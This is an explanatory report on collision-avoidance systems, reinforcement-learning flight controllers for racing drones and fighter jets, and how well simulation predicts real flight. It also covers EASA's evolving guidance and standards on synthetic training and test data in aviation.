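On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet's TCAS gave a traffic alert 19 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent. Engineers had set this limit partly because aircraft waiting on the ground were triggering advisories in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders signal whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had lowered the limit.

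For the investigation, Lincoln Laboratory replayed the encounter with different equipment. It used radar data and a more accurate reconstruction of both flight paths, and ran each case at least 100 times with different sensor errors. The simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts but followed every resolution advisory after 5 seconds.

| Equipment | Lower limit for resolution advisories on the jet | Result compared with the jet's actual system |
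|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet | Unchanged | Traffic alert 8 seconds earlier, no resolution advisory |
| TCAS on the jet | 300 feet | Risk of a near collision more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS on the jet | Unchanged | Risk more than 50% lower |

In its current form, ACAS Xa would thus have given the crew more warning but no instruction, because the altitude limit is a separate rule that overrides the optimised table. Lowering the limit gave most of the benefit even with the old TCAS logic.

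These percentages apply to one encounter and assume that pilots always obey the advisories. They also don't show how many unnecessary advisories a 300-foot limit would cause on ordinary landings, and a sudden climb just before touchdown has its own risks. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits before requiring them. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the same airport. Replaying recorded traffic from those events and from thousands of uneventful landings would give an estimate of both the benefit and the number of nuisance alerts.

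The NTSB also recommended requiring ACAS X on new and existing airliners. *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that 47 of the investigation's 50 recommendations were still open in December 2026. By then, congressional negotiators had agreed on a bill to require, by the end of 2031, equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts. In an NTSB simulation, such equipment with spoken alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

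### Drones and helicopters

The ACAS Xu standard was published in 2020. The system can tell a drone's remote pilot to turn as well as to climb or descend, and it gives earlier guidance on how to stay well clear of other aircraft. A table of the best manoeuvres in all three dimensions at once would have been too large, so the designers optimised horizontal and vertical advice separately. The combined advice may therefore not be the best overall. Another version, ACAS sXu, is for small drones.

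The encounter data for ACAS Xu are weaker than those for ACAS Xa. There were too few radar recordings of large drones meeting other aircraft, so the designers used encounter models based on aircraft with pilots on board. Drones may fly more slowly, turn differently and follow other kinds of routes, and their pilots respond over a radio link that adds a delay. Importance sampling cannot correct for these differences, because the weights come from the same models.

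In Stroeve's ten-minute simulations of slow drones, a drone that strictly followed the guidance for staying well clear never got past another drone when both flew at 110 knots and their paths crossed at 45 degrees. It turned away, turned back towards its route, met the other drone again and turned away once more. When the paths crossed at 90 degrees, it got past but flew an extra 5.1 kilometres. A sensible remote pilot would probably slow down or pass behind the other drone, but an autopilot that followed the guidance exactly might not. The encounter would still count as a success if the simulation ended at the first closest approach.

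ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, was still in draft in January 2026, and no equipment was on sale. Helicopters have flown for decades, so its designers should have more recordings than they had for drones. But helicopters often fly low, where radar can miss them because it needs a clear line of sight. Under the draft, the system gives no alerts below 200 feet, which prevented a warning in some of the Washington replays. Lincoln Laboratory expects a much larger safety benefit if the limit is lowered to 100 feet.

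## Flight controllers trained in simulation and flown on real aircraft

The designers of ACAS X could compute the best advisory for every situation because they had reduced an encounter to a manageable grid of states. A racing drone's position, speed, tilt and motor speeds have too many combinations for this approach, so developers use reinforcement learning. A neural network flies a simulated aircraft, a program scores what happens, and training adjusts the network to score higher. Training starts in simulation because an untrained network crashes constantly. For fighter jets, *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) adds that real flight data is scarce, costly and often classified.

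Controllers trained in simulation have raced drones against human champions, and the published results include the crashes. AI agents have also flown crewed fighter jets, but the organisations involved have published much less about the agents' performance.

### Rewarding what works only in the simulator

Training searches for the controller with the highest expected total reward

J = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

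where rₜ is the reward at step t and the average is over simulated flights. The real aircraft does not appear in this formula. If the simulator makes a manoeuvre easier than it really is, controllers that use the manoeuvre score higher, and training favours them. Errors in the simulated physics therefore do more harm here than random errors in a detector's training pictures, because training selects behaviour that benefits from them.

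Suppose a drone has to make a 90-degree turn with a radius of 10 metres and then pass through a gate 1.5 metres wide. The radius of a turn is v²/a, where v is the speed and a is the sideways acceleration. In the simulator the drone can reach 40 m/s², so it can take the turn at 20 m/s. If the real drone can reach only 36 m/s², its turn at that speed has a radius of 11.1 metres and it misses the gate. A controller that took the turn at 17.3 m/s would need only 30 m/s², so the real drone would get through as well. But the turn would take 0.12 seconds longer, so the controller would receive a lower reward in the simulator.

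Domain randomisation can change which controller scores higher. If the simulator picked a random maximum acceleration between 32 and 48 m/s² for each flight, the fast turn would miss the gate about a third of the time. With a large enough penalty for crashing, the slower turn would then score higher.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, used real flights to correct the simulator instead. As Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe it, the controller is a small network. It receives the drone's estimated position, speed and attitude, the corners of the next gate and its own last command. It outputs the total thrust and the rates of rotation, which are also what a human pilot commands. At each step its reward is

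r = progress towards the gate + keeping the gate in view + smoothness − crash penalty

The team trained and corrected it as follows:

1. They trained the controller in the simulator for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. They flew it around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. External motion-capture cameras told it exactly where it was.
3. They compared the drone's own estimates of its position, speed and attitude with those from the cameras. The errors varied from run to run, so the team fitted a statistical model (a Gaussian process) that can generate new errors of the same kind.
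4. They compared the real accelerations with the simulated ones. These errors mostly repeated themselves, so a simpler correction was enough. For any simulated moment, the program finds the five most similar recorded moments and adds their average error.
5. They trained the controller for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

If the original simulator gives an acceleration of 30 m/s², and the real acceleration in the five most similar recorded moments was on average 1.5 m/s² lower than simulated, the corrected simulator gives 28.5 m/s². A second round of real flights and corrections changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

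Fifty seconds is very little flight data, but Swift also used other real data. Kaufmann and colleagues had already fitted the simulator's aerodynamics to motion-capture recordings from the same track, and its battery and motor models to flight logs. The corrections depend on the drone, the track and the surroundings, so a new venue would need new flights with motion capture.

### What happened without the corrections

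Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three alternatives: a controller trained in an idealised simulator, one trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional program that follows a precomputed fastest path. All four completed the track when the physics was simple and the drone knew exactly where it was. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensing errors, none of the alternatives completed a single lap, while Swift slowed down only slightly.

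This comparison took place in simulation, and the sensing errors came from the same error model used to train Swift. Swift had therefore practiced with the errors that caused the other controllers to fail. The team acknowledges that this is not entirely fair and also gave the other controllers access to the error model. With that access they completed more of the track, but only Swift completed it reliably. The results are good evidence that a controller needs some preparation for sensing errors, but weaker evidence that fitted corrections are the only kind of preparation that works.

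An earlier experiment also suggests that sensing is the harder part. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes time trials held in Zurich in June 2022, in which a controller trained by reinforcement learning beat the three champions whom Swift later raced. But the controller had near-perfect position data from motion capture, which no human pilot has.

Swift raced using only its own sensors and won 15 of 25 races, including most of those against each pilot. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. If the races were independent, 15 wins would be consistent with a true win rate from 39% to 79%, so the result shows that Swift was about as good as the champions but not that it was better.

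Swift lost four races by colliding with the other drone, four by hitting a gate and two because it was slower. The controller received no information about its opponent, so improving the simulated aerodynamics would not have taught it to avoid the other drone. Swift also always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas human pilots could slow down when they had a safe lead.

### A race without motion capture

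In April 2025, teams at a competition in Abu Dhabi could not use the equipment that Swift's corrections relied on. The organisers supplied identical drones with one forward-looking camera each, and banned external positioning and precise measurement of the track. MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, won. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports top speeds of about 100 km/h.

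Their controller has three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The team wrote a fairly detailed model of the drone and measured some of its properties, partly by throwing it spinning through the air without propellers. They then varied nearly all of the properties in training, most of them by 50% for the slowest, most cautious controller and a few by only 15 or 20% for the fastest. Unlike Swift's developers, they did not fit track-specific corrections.

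Each race was two laps through 11 gates. MonoRace finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, while the fastest human time in the knockout was 19.14. None of its three human opponents finished their heat against it. The official results for the final show no finishing time for either drone, so MonoRace presumably won by getting further before it crashed. Its lead of about two and a half seconds over the fastest human time is large, though it flew only three heats.

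DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that the research appeared in *Science Robotics* in October 2026.

### Good predictions of speed, poor predictions of crashes

MonoRace is one of the few cases so far to compare simulated and real failure rates. Bahnam and colleagues ran each controller 100 times in the simulator, with every property of the drone varied by 30%. Each controller's name below gives its fastest real time in seconds.

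| Controller | Completed in simulation | Completed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| M23 | about 90% | 38 of 43 flights (88%) |
| M17 | about 90% | 5 of 7 flights (71%) |

Average simulated times were close to the real ones. For M23, the validation gap is only about 2 percentage points, but that agreement is partly luck. With 43 flights, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 25%. Most of M23's real failures came from hardware or from ongoing work on the software, neither of which the simulator included. The simulated failures came from deliberately varied physics, so the similar rates don't show that the simulator predicted the causes of the real failures.

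Both of M17's crashes began when hard turns and vibration exceeded the accelerometer's 16 g limit. The readings became wildly wrong, and the drone lost track of its position. In response, the team used the simulator's equations in flight. When the measured acceleration differs from the drone model's prediction by more than 22 m/s², the program uses the prediction instead of the sensor reading. M17 completed two of four flights before this change and all three afterwards. Three flights are weak evidence, since a drone that crashed half the time would complete three in a row one time in eight. Recordings of the earlier crashes provide stronger evidence, because the corrected program tracked the drone accurately in them up to the gate it hit.

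A camera cable bent under acceleration and picked up interference from nearby electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images across ten flights. Two of those flights ended in crashes. The drone could complete the track with half of its images corrupted because several checks rejected false gate corners. Errors in the simulated physics caused less trouble than the sensor faults. On the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the simulator's standard values by more than 30%, but the controller coped.

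The team also used real data on site. They trained the gate detector on seven synthetic images for every real one. After a crash or repair, they flew a lap with a cautious controller and compared where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have appeared, to work out how far the camera had shifted.

### Correct the simulator or vary it?

In Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison, a controller trained with domain randomisation could not complete a lap, but Bahnam and colleagues won a championship with MonoRace, which was also trained that way. The experiments differ too much to settle whether domain randomisation is better than Swift's method of measuring and removing errors. MonoRace's developers started from a more detailed drone model than the idealised one used for the randomised controller in Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison, varied it heavily, and used a different method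 to estimate the drone's position. They also needed the wide variation to cover errors that Swift's developers had measured and removed.

Varying the simulation makes a controller slower, because one that must work on many different drones cannot push any of them to its limit. M23, with the widest variation, was about 7 seconds slower than the fastest controller, though the team had also changed the rewards. A test that flew controllers trained by each method on the same drone and track, with the same position estimates, would show how much of the difference comes from the training method.

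Neither method closes the gap that caused most of the trouble in Abu Dhabi. Bahnam and colleagues note that their controller assumes perfect position estimates but never receives them. *SkyDreamer* (2025) presents a controller for the same type of drone that converts camera images, processed to mark the pixels belonging to gates, into motor commands without a separate position estimate. It flew an inverted loop on the real drone even though the processed images were of poor quality. With this approach, training can include errors in perception as well as in flight, but a simulated camera will probably not reproduce a loose cable unless someone thinks to include one.

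### Humans win the next season

A human pilot did better against AI at the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026. Minchan Kim of South Korea beat the drone of TII Racing, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, by five heats to four. TII Racing set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds, ahead of the Delft team's 12.832, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*.

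*Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how Kim often let the AI drone lead and waited for it to crash. In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a TII researcher, said that unfamiliar lighting affects the camera and that disturbances from a nearby drone can make the AI lose control. Her team trains with simulated disturbances, but she said that some problems only show up after a real flight. These admissions are more credible because they come from the losing team's own institute. Only one of four drones completed the track in an all-autonomous race at the same event.

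*On Your Own* (2025), a paper from the same institute, had also found a human slightly faster than a drone flying without motion capture, with a lap time of 5.04 seconds against the drone's 5.60. The best autonomous drones are therefore close to the best pilots, and the winner depends on the track, the lighting and how often the drone crashes.

The defence company Anduril has since run a contest in which teams had to progress from simulation to real drones. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, an article in Czech from autumn 2026, reports that about 3,000 teams entered its AI Grand Prix. Two virtual rounds reduced them to 15, who then flew identical real drones in California. Each team had four drones and was eliminated once it had wrecked them all. One drone flew into the first gate at full speed. The Czech team flew very cautiously and came ninth, with two drones left.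 If Anduril published every team's results in both stages, outsiders could measure how well success in the simulator predicted success with real drones.

### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

Controllers for crewed fighters have also moved from simulation to real aircraft, though with fewer flights. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. In August 2020, agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced pilot five rounds to nil in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one of the competing agents, which had several specialised controllers and learned when to switch between them.

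The Washington Times (2024), citing a DARPA video, reported that the agent that won 5–0 had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. As with the drone's turn, if the reward leaves out a rule, training does not teach the agent to obey it, and some of the agent's advantage may come from breaking it. The score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent that follows the rules would perform in the air.

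In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA had planned to test on smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, saving a year or more. The agents first faced simulated opponents and used simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without specifying what differed or by how much.

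The programme had completed 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place. The Air Force Research Laboratory said engineers could switch between onboard agents within minutes, and Defense News (2024) reported that they sometimes uploaded new software during a flight.

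Frequent software changes help developers learn quickly, but they make the flights harder to use as evidence. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots never had to take over. If a single, unchanged agent had flown 21 flights without a takeover, its true takeover rate could still be as high as 13% per flight (at 95% confidence). These flights involved several agents whose software kept changing, so they don't support even that estimate for any one version.

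Officials declined to say how often the AI won. They told Defense News that the purpose was to show they could test such agents safely, and the lack of takeovers supports that narrower claim.

### Safety pilots and flight limits

A safety pilot lets a test team fly an agent it does not fully trust, but also limits what the team can test. If the aircraft descends at 100 metres per second and the pilot needs two seconds to notice a mistake and take over, it loses 200 metres before the recovery starts, and more while it pulls out. The team therefore has to set a minimum height well above the ground, and the agent's behaviour below that height remains untested in flight. Similarly, a minimum distance from the other aircraft leaves combat at closer range untested.

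Limits also change how failures should be counted. A racing drone that makes a bad turn visibly hits the gate, but if a pilot takes over early, nobody knows whether the agent would have recovered. A useful test report would therefore list takeovers, near-breaches of each limit, and what the simulator predicted would have happened next. The lack of takeovers on the X-62A means less if we don't know how close the agents came to the limits.

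### The X-62A since 2023

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a US Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A tests did not include real sensors, uncooperative opponents, or missions other than air-to-air combat. Giving an agent its opponent's exact position makes its task easier, just as motion capture did for the drones.

The Air Force has since added a real sensor, an infrared pod that an agent used in April 2026 to find and intercept a T-38 training jet. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. This is the most useful number published about the aircraft so far because it counts repeated attempts at one task. Even if no attempts failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. The T-38 was also a test target that wasn't trying to hide.

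Lockheed Martin has tested an AI agent that evades missiles. According to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, engineers calibrated an F-16 simulator to match the X-62A and compared the agent's behaviour in flight and in simulation at over 100 test points. This is the right kind of experiment, but the article reports the company's conclusion that behaviour carried over consistently without giving the measured differences outsiders would need to check it.

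In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 while a human supervised. The aircraft is one of a small group converted from ordinary Air Force jets. The X-62A is getting a better radar and more computing power. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports over 30 proposals for tests in the 2027 and 2028 financial years. Pilots will remain on board to keep the tests safe.

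### Centaur in the Gripen E

The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The flights were practice for combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and fire missiles from a distance. Saab (2025) says Centaur carried out complex manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on standby.

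Only the third flight had a real opponent, a Gripen D with a human pilot. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* says the first two took place "via a simulator". This probably means the opponent was simulated, since Saab counts all three as flights with Centaur in the aircraft. Breaking Defense, quoting Saab, reports that in the third flight Centaur used data from the Gripen E's sensors to follow the other jet.

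Helsing says it trains Centaur by reinforcement learning, and GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports that the trials included changed mission settings and missing data. Executives said integrating the agent took only six months, according to *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* (2025). This suggests that the aircraft's software is flexible, but it does not show how well the simulator matched the aircraft. Janes reported that more tests would follow, but as of December 2026 there appear to be no public figures comparing Centaur's decisions in flight with those in simulation.

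Errors in the simulated aerodynamics may also matter less in combat beyond visual range than in racing through gates, because a jet that turns slightly wider than expected 50 kilometres from its opponent has time to correct. Errors in the simulated radar, missiles or opponent probably matter more, but companies and air forces are least likely to describe those parts of the simulation.

### What drones and jets can show

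The published evidence differs in kind as well as in quantity:

| Tests | Real flights | Published failures | Published comparison with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 25 races and hundreds of practice laps | 10 losses, with causes | Errors in sensing and acceleration |
| MonoRace, M23 only | 43 flights | 5 | Times and completion rates |
| X-62A, 2022–23 | 21 flights | No takeovers, combat results withheld | "Some differences" |
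| Gripen E | 3 flights | Apparently none | Apparently none |

Other researchers can examine the methods and results of the drone studies, and Kaufmann and colleagues released their recordings of the races. Nearly everything public about the jets comes from the programmes and companies, often through news reports that repeat their statements. These statements can be enough to confirm that a flight took place and the aircraft landed safely, but not to judge how well an agent performed or how good its simulator was.

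After a racing drone crashes into a gate, the team can repair it and fly the same controller again that afternoon. Repeated flights let the team measure failure rates and find causes of failure that nobody had simulated. Developers cannot use these results to estimate a jet's failure rate, because the drone weighs about a kilogram and a race lasts less than half a minute on a known indoor track. Jet developers also have decades of flight and wind-tunnel data, so their simulated aerodynamics may well be more accurate than a drone team's.

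The lessons about sensors and other aircraft are more likely to carry over. Both Swift and MonoRace flew well once their developers had dealt with errors in the physics. But bad sensor readings caused several of MonoRace's crashes, and Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent. The X-62A tests began without real sensors, and Centaur had a real opponent in only one flight, so there is the least public evidence about the problems that troubled the drones most. Air forces could provide some of that evidence without revealing tactics. For a fixed version of an agent, they could publish the number of attempts at each task, the number of takeovers, and how often the aircraft left the range of positions that the simulator had predicted.

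## What regulators and standards ask of simulated data

Airline pilots practise engine failures and other emergencies in simulators, which regulators accept only if they have passed a long series of comparisons with the real aircraft. There appears to be no equivalent set of tests for simulators that train or test AI models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the EU, has published some of the most detailed guidance. EASA allows synthetic data for training, prefers operational data for testing, and leaves many details for developers to settle with the agency in each project.

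### How a simulator qualifies for pilot training

One test in the US rules concerns the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed. A test crew disturbs a real aircraft in cruise and records the oscillation. Engineers then repeat the manoeuvre in the simulator from the same starting conditions. Each cycle in the simulator must last within 10% of the real time, so if the real aircraft takes 60 seconds, the simulator must take between 54 and 66. The simulator's oscillation must also die away or grow at nearly the same rate as the real one.

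Other tests cover climbs, landings and the forces on the controls, and pilots also judge how the simulator feels to fly. The tolerances suit human trainees, who would hardly notice a six-second difference in a minute-long oscillation and can adapt to small differences between the simulator and the aircraft.

A learned controller may not adapt, and it may have learned to depend on small errors in the simulated physics, like the racing drone in the earlier example that missed its gate. The qualification tests also compare the simulator with the aircraft at a limited number of speeds, heights and weights, while a controller may spend much of its training in other conditions.

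Passing the visual tests is even weaker evidence of the quality of a runway detector's training images. The tests measure what matters to the human eye, such as brightness and contrast, but not camera noise or fine texture, which a neural network may rely on even though a pilot ignores them. Resolution is less of a concern. The highest grades of simulator must show details as small as 2 arcminutes, a thirtieth of a degree, while one pixel in the LARD 2.0 images covers about 3.5 arcminutes, so such a simulator shows more detail than the detector could use.

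AI developers could still borrow the method, in which someone records how the real aircraft behaves, the regulator sets the tolerances in advance, and the approval applies to one stated use. A simulator for training AI would need different measurements and, for control tasks, probably tighter tolerances.

### Learning assurance

Developers of conventional flight software show that their code follows from written requirements. Nobody can do this for the millions of weights in a neural network, because training sets them. EASA instead uses learning assurance, in which developers control and document the data and training closely enough to justify confidence in the finished model.

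The process is W-shaped, as *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains, with one V for designing the model and another for putting it on the aircraft's hardware. In practice, developers:

1. define the operational design domain (ODD) and write requirements for the data;
2. collect, label and prepare the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets;
3. train the model and check it on the test set;
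4. convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and check it again.

EASA has developers use the test set in both checks, so if the set consists of unrealistic synthetic images, the second check will have the same error as the first.

### Real test data, with additions

EASA developed some of these ideas with Daedalean, the Swiss company whose landing system flew in Florida. In their first joint study, published in 2020, they wrote that tests on synthetic data supplement tests on real data but do not replace them.

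In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with people and can act automatically under their supervision. The paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA can refer to it when certifying a particular product.

EASA lets developers fill gaps in incomplete or unrepresentative recorded data with data "coming from models, digital twins, virtual sensors". It is more cautious about the test set, which "should be ideally collected from real data, complemented by synthetic data where appropriate", for example for conditions at or beyond the aircraft's safe flight limits.

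EASA makes one exception, for surrogate models, which imitate a slower or larger program. The small networks that copy the ACAS Xu tables are an example. Because the tables supply the correct answers, data computed from them are enough to test whether a network matches them, but not whether the tables give good advice to real aircraft. A runway detector trained on X-Plane images would presumably not count as a surrogate, because it is meant to find real runways rather than imitate X-Plane.

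The position therefore changed little between 2020 and 2024. "Ideally" makes the later version slightly softer, and the exception for surrogates is a sensible clarification. But developers can't determine from "ideally" or "where appropriate" how many real images are enough.

Suppose a test set has 20,000 synthetic images and 200 real ones, and a detector misses the runway in 20 of each. Its miss rate is 0.1% on the synthetic images and 10% on the real ones, but only 0.2% overall. A developer could describe this test set as real data with synthetic additions and report a figure that depends almost entirely on the simulator. Reporting the two miss rates separately would prevent this.

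### Completeness and representativeness

EASA also wants data sets to be representative and to cover the whole ODD, which it calls completeness. One method it suggests for assessing completeness is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the data points in each. A runway detector's ODD might have five parameters, for example distance, sideways angle, descent angle, bank and time of day. Dividing each into ten intervals gives 100,000 boxes. Drawing 100,000 images uniformly at random would leave about 37% of the boxes empty.

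A developer can easily meet this requirement with a simulator by generating an image for every empty box. Filling the same boxes with real images would take an enormous number of flights, some of them dangerous. But a full box shows only that the developer asked for an image in those conditions, and if the simulator draws fog badly, the images in the fog boxes will be bad too.

For representativeness, EASA asks developers to verify that the data come from "the right distribution". It lists the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test as one possible method for simple quantities such as altitude or time of day. However, the distance this test measures barely changes when rare conditions are missing. If 1% of real approaches take place at night, a set of 5,000 images with no night scenes would usually pass, because the distance would be about 0.01 and the test rejects a set of that size only above about 0.019.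 Counting boxes would reveal the gap, so it is better to use both methods.

EASA acknowledges that checks on simple quantities can be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It also describes a program that estimates whether a set of images comes from the expected distribution. Developers would test the program on image sets from inside and outside that distribution. Because the program needs no labels, real images would take less work to use, though somebody still has to collect them.

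*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) presents a method for checking simulated data against EASA's requirement. It takes the ODD and the simulated data as given, and compares the data with the distribution prescribed for the ODD. This can reveal mistakes in the generator, but it does not establish whether the prescribed distribution is right. A developer can pass this kind of check by programming the simulator to draw from that distribution. If the developer underestimated how often other aircraft turn suddenly, the data can match the prescribed distribution perfectly and still be wrong about real traffic.

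Teams can also define the ODD differently. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents an ODD for PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, in finer detail than earlier ODDs for the same task. Simulated data that covers one team's ODD could therefore leave gaps in another's.

### Independence and traceability

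For safety-related systems, EASA asks for a test set that has "no common data point" with the training and validation data. Read literally, this rule is too weak for synthetic data. The generated flight diversions described earlier would have satisfied it, even though the generators had learned from the test cases. A better rule would be to set the test records aside before training the generator.

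Developers must also be able to trace every data set to its source and repeat every operation on it. This is easier with synthetic data, because developers can generate the data again if they have kept the software version, the settings and the random numbers. It is harder when the images come from an online map service that replaces its satellite photographs. A digital twin that updates itself with live data has the same problem, so its developers would need to save the version they used for each test.

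EASA's list of possible errors includes differences between the cameras used in development and in service, and collecting all the data from a single source. The LARD 2.0 results are also a good reason not to rely on a single simulator.

EASA also asks developers for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model could perform in operation than in development. It admits that for large neural networks these bounds are often too loose to be useful unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. Synthetic training data add another difficulty, because the usual theory assumes that training data and operational inputs come from the same distribution, which the simulator's developer is still trying to establish.

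### MLEAP's search for better methods

EASA hoped to get firmer methods from MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024) draws on more than 80 references and identifies over 15 factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative. The researchers tried methods on simple example data first, then on aviation tasks, including detecting aircraft damage in photographs, transcribing controllers' speech and reproducing the ACAS Xu tables.

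None of the methods could isolate the effect of even a few of these factors. Galibert and colleagues call the methods' results "fuzzy" and conclude that they require rigorous expert analysis. The results were useful for tables and images, but not for speech. EASA had written in the concept paper two months earlier that it expected the final report to explain how and when to use such methods. The report helps developers choose among them, but doesn't provide a test that is sufficient on its own.

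The project recommends starting from the ODD to specify the data, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what is missing. Simulators suit this approach well. If a detector often misses runways when the sun is low, the developer can generate more low-sun images the same day. But testing on synthetic images reveals only weaknesses that appear in the simulator. If real runways have worn markings and the simulated ones are always freshly painted, the model's synthetic scores will not show that the data needs worn markings.

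### The EU rules in preparation

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents them as aviation's response to the EU's AI Act and intends to maintain the current level of safety. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without labels. Reinforcement learning is to follow later.

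In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, regulatory staff at the flight simulator maker CAE describe the proposed requirements as high-level and independent of any particular technology. A framework this general can cover both runway detection and air traffic control, but it is unlikely to include numerical tolerances like those for the phugoid. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

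The consultation closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments and that the second proposal was still to come. It is too early to know whether the final rules will keep the concept paper's preference for real test data. If the binding rules kept the words "ideally" and "where appropriate", developers would face much the same uncertainty as now.

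In June 2026, EASA also published a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, which may operate with the human user remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Developers of such systems rely on simulation the most.

The closest Issue 02 comes to simulator qualification is an objective that developers should state how far they rely on the training environment and "qualify the environment accordingly". EASA describes this environment as hardware and software but doesn't make clear whether it includes the simulator. Including the simulator would make sense for reinforcement learning.

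EASA gave Asia-Pacific regulators a shorter account of its approach in September 2026. The paper suggests asking developers how they selected and labelled their data, whether the data are representative, and whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions (EASA, 2026). It does not mention synthetic data, although developers may have little other data for abnormal conditions such as an engine failure just before touchdown.

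The same paper states that an AI-based tool companies use in their work may not need formal qualification if people or other programs fully and independently check its output, but does need it if a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output. Applying this principle to simulators in general would mean lighter requirements for one that only supplies training images, as long as the developer then tests the model thoroughly on real images. The requirements should be much stricter if the simulator also supplies the main test results, because nobody has checked those results against anything real.

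### ED-324/ARP6983

Regulators usually leave the details of compliance to industry standards. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, and the US-based SAE International are jointly preparing the main standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. The draft covers models that developers train offline, before the system enters service, using labelled data.

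ED-324 uses the same W-shaped process as EASA and relies heavily on existing standards for aircraft software and hardware. Developers therefore have to specify and check their data before training, then verify the model again on the aircraft's hardware. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, EASA is expected to recognise the standard, so a developer who follows it would meet the corresponding rules. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes it as a process standard. Such standards generally prescribe steps and records rather than acceptance thresholds, so ED-324 will probably not state how closely a simulated runway must resemble a real one.

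Publication of the standard has been delayed. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, a presentation to an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft and gave 31 December as the target.

The working group plans a separate report on how reinforcement learning fits the standard and what the standard lacks for it. The target date for that report, and for others with supporting information and examples, is 30 June 2027.

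| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Kinds of learning covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published, guidance only | Supervised and unsupervised |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA's responses to comments awaited in September | Supervised and unsupervised |
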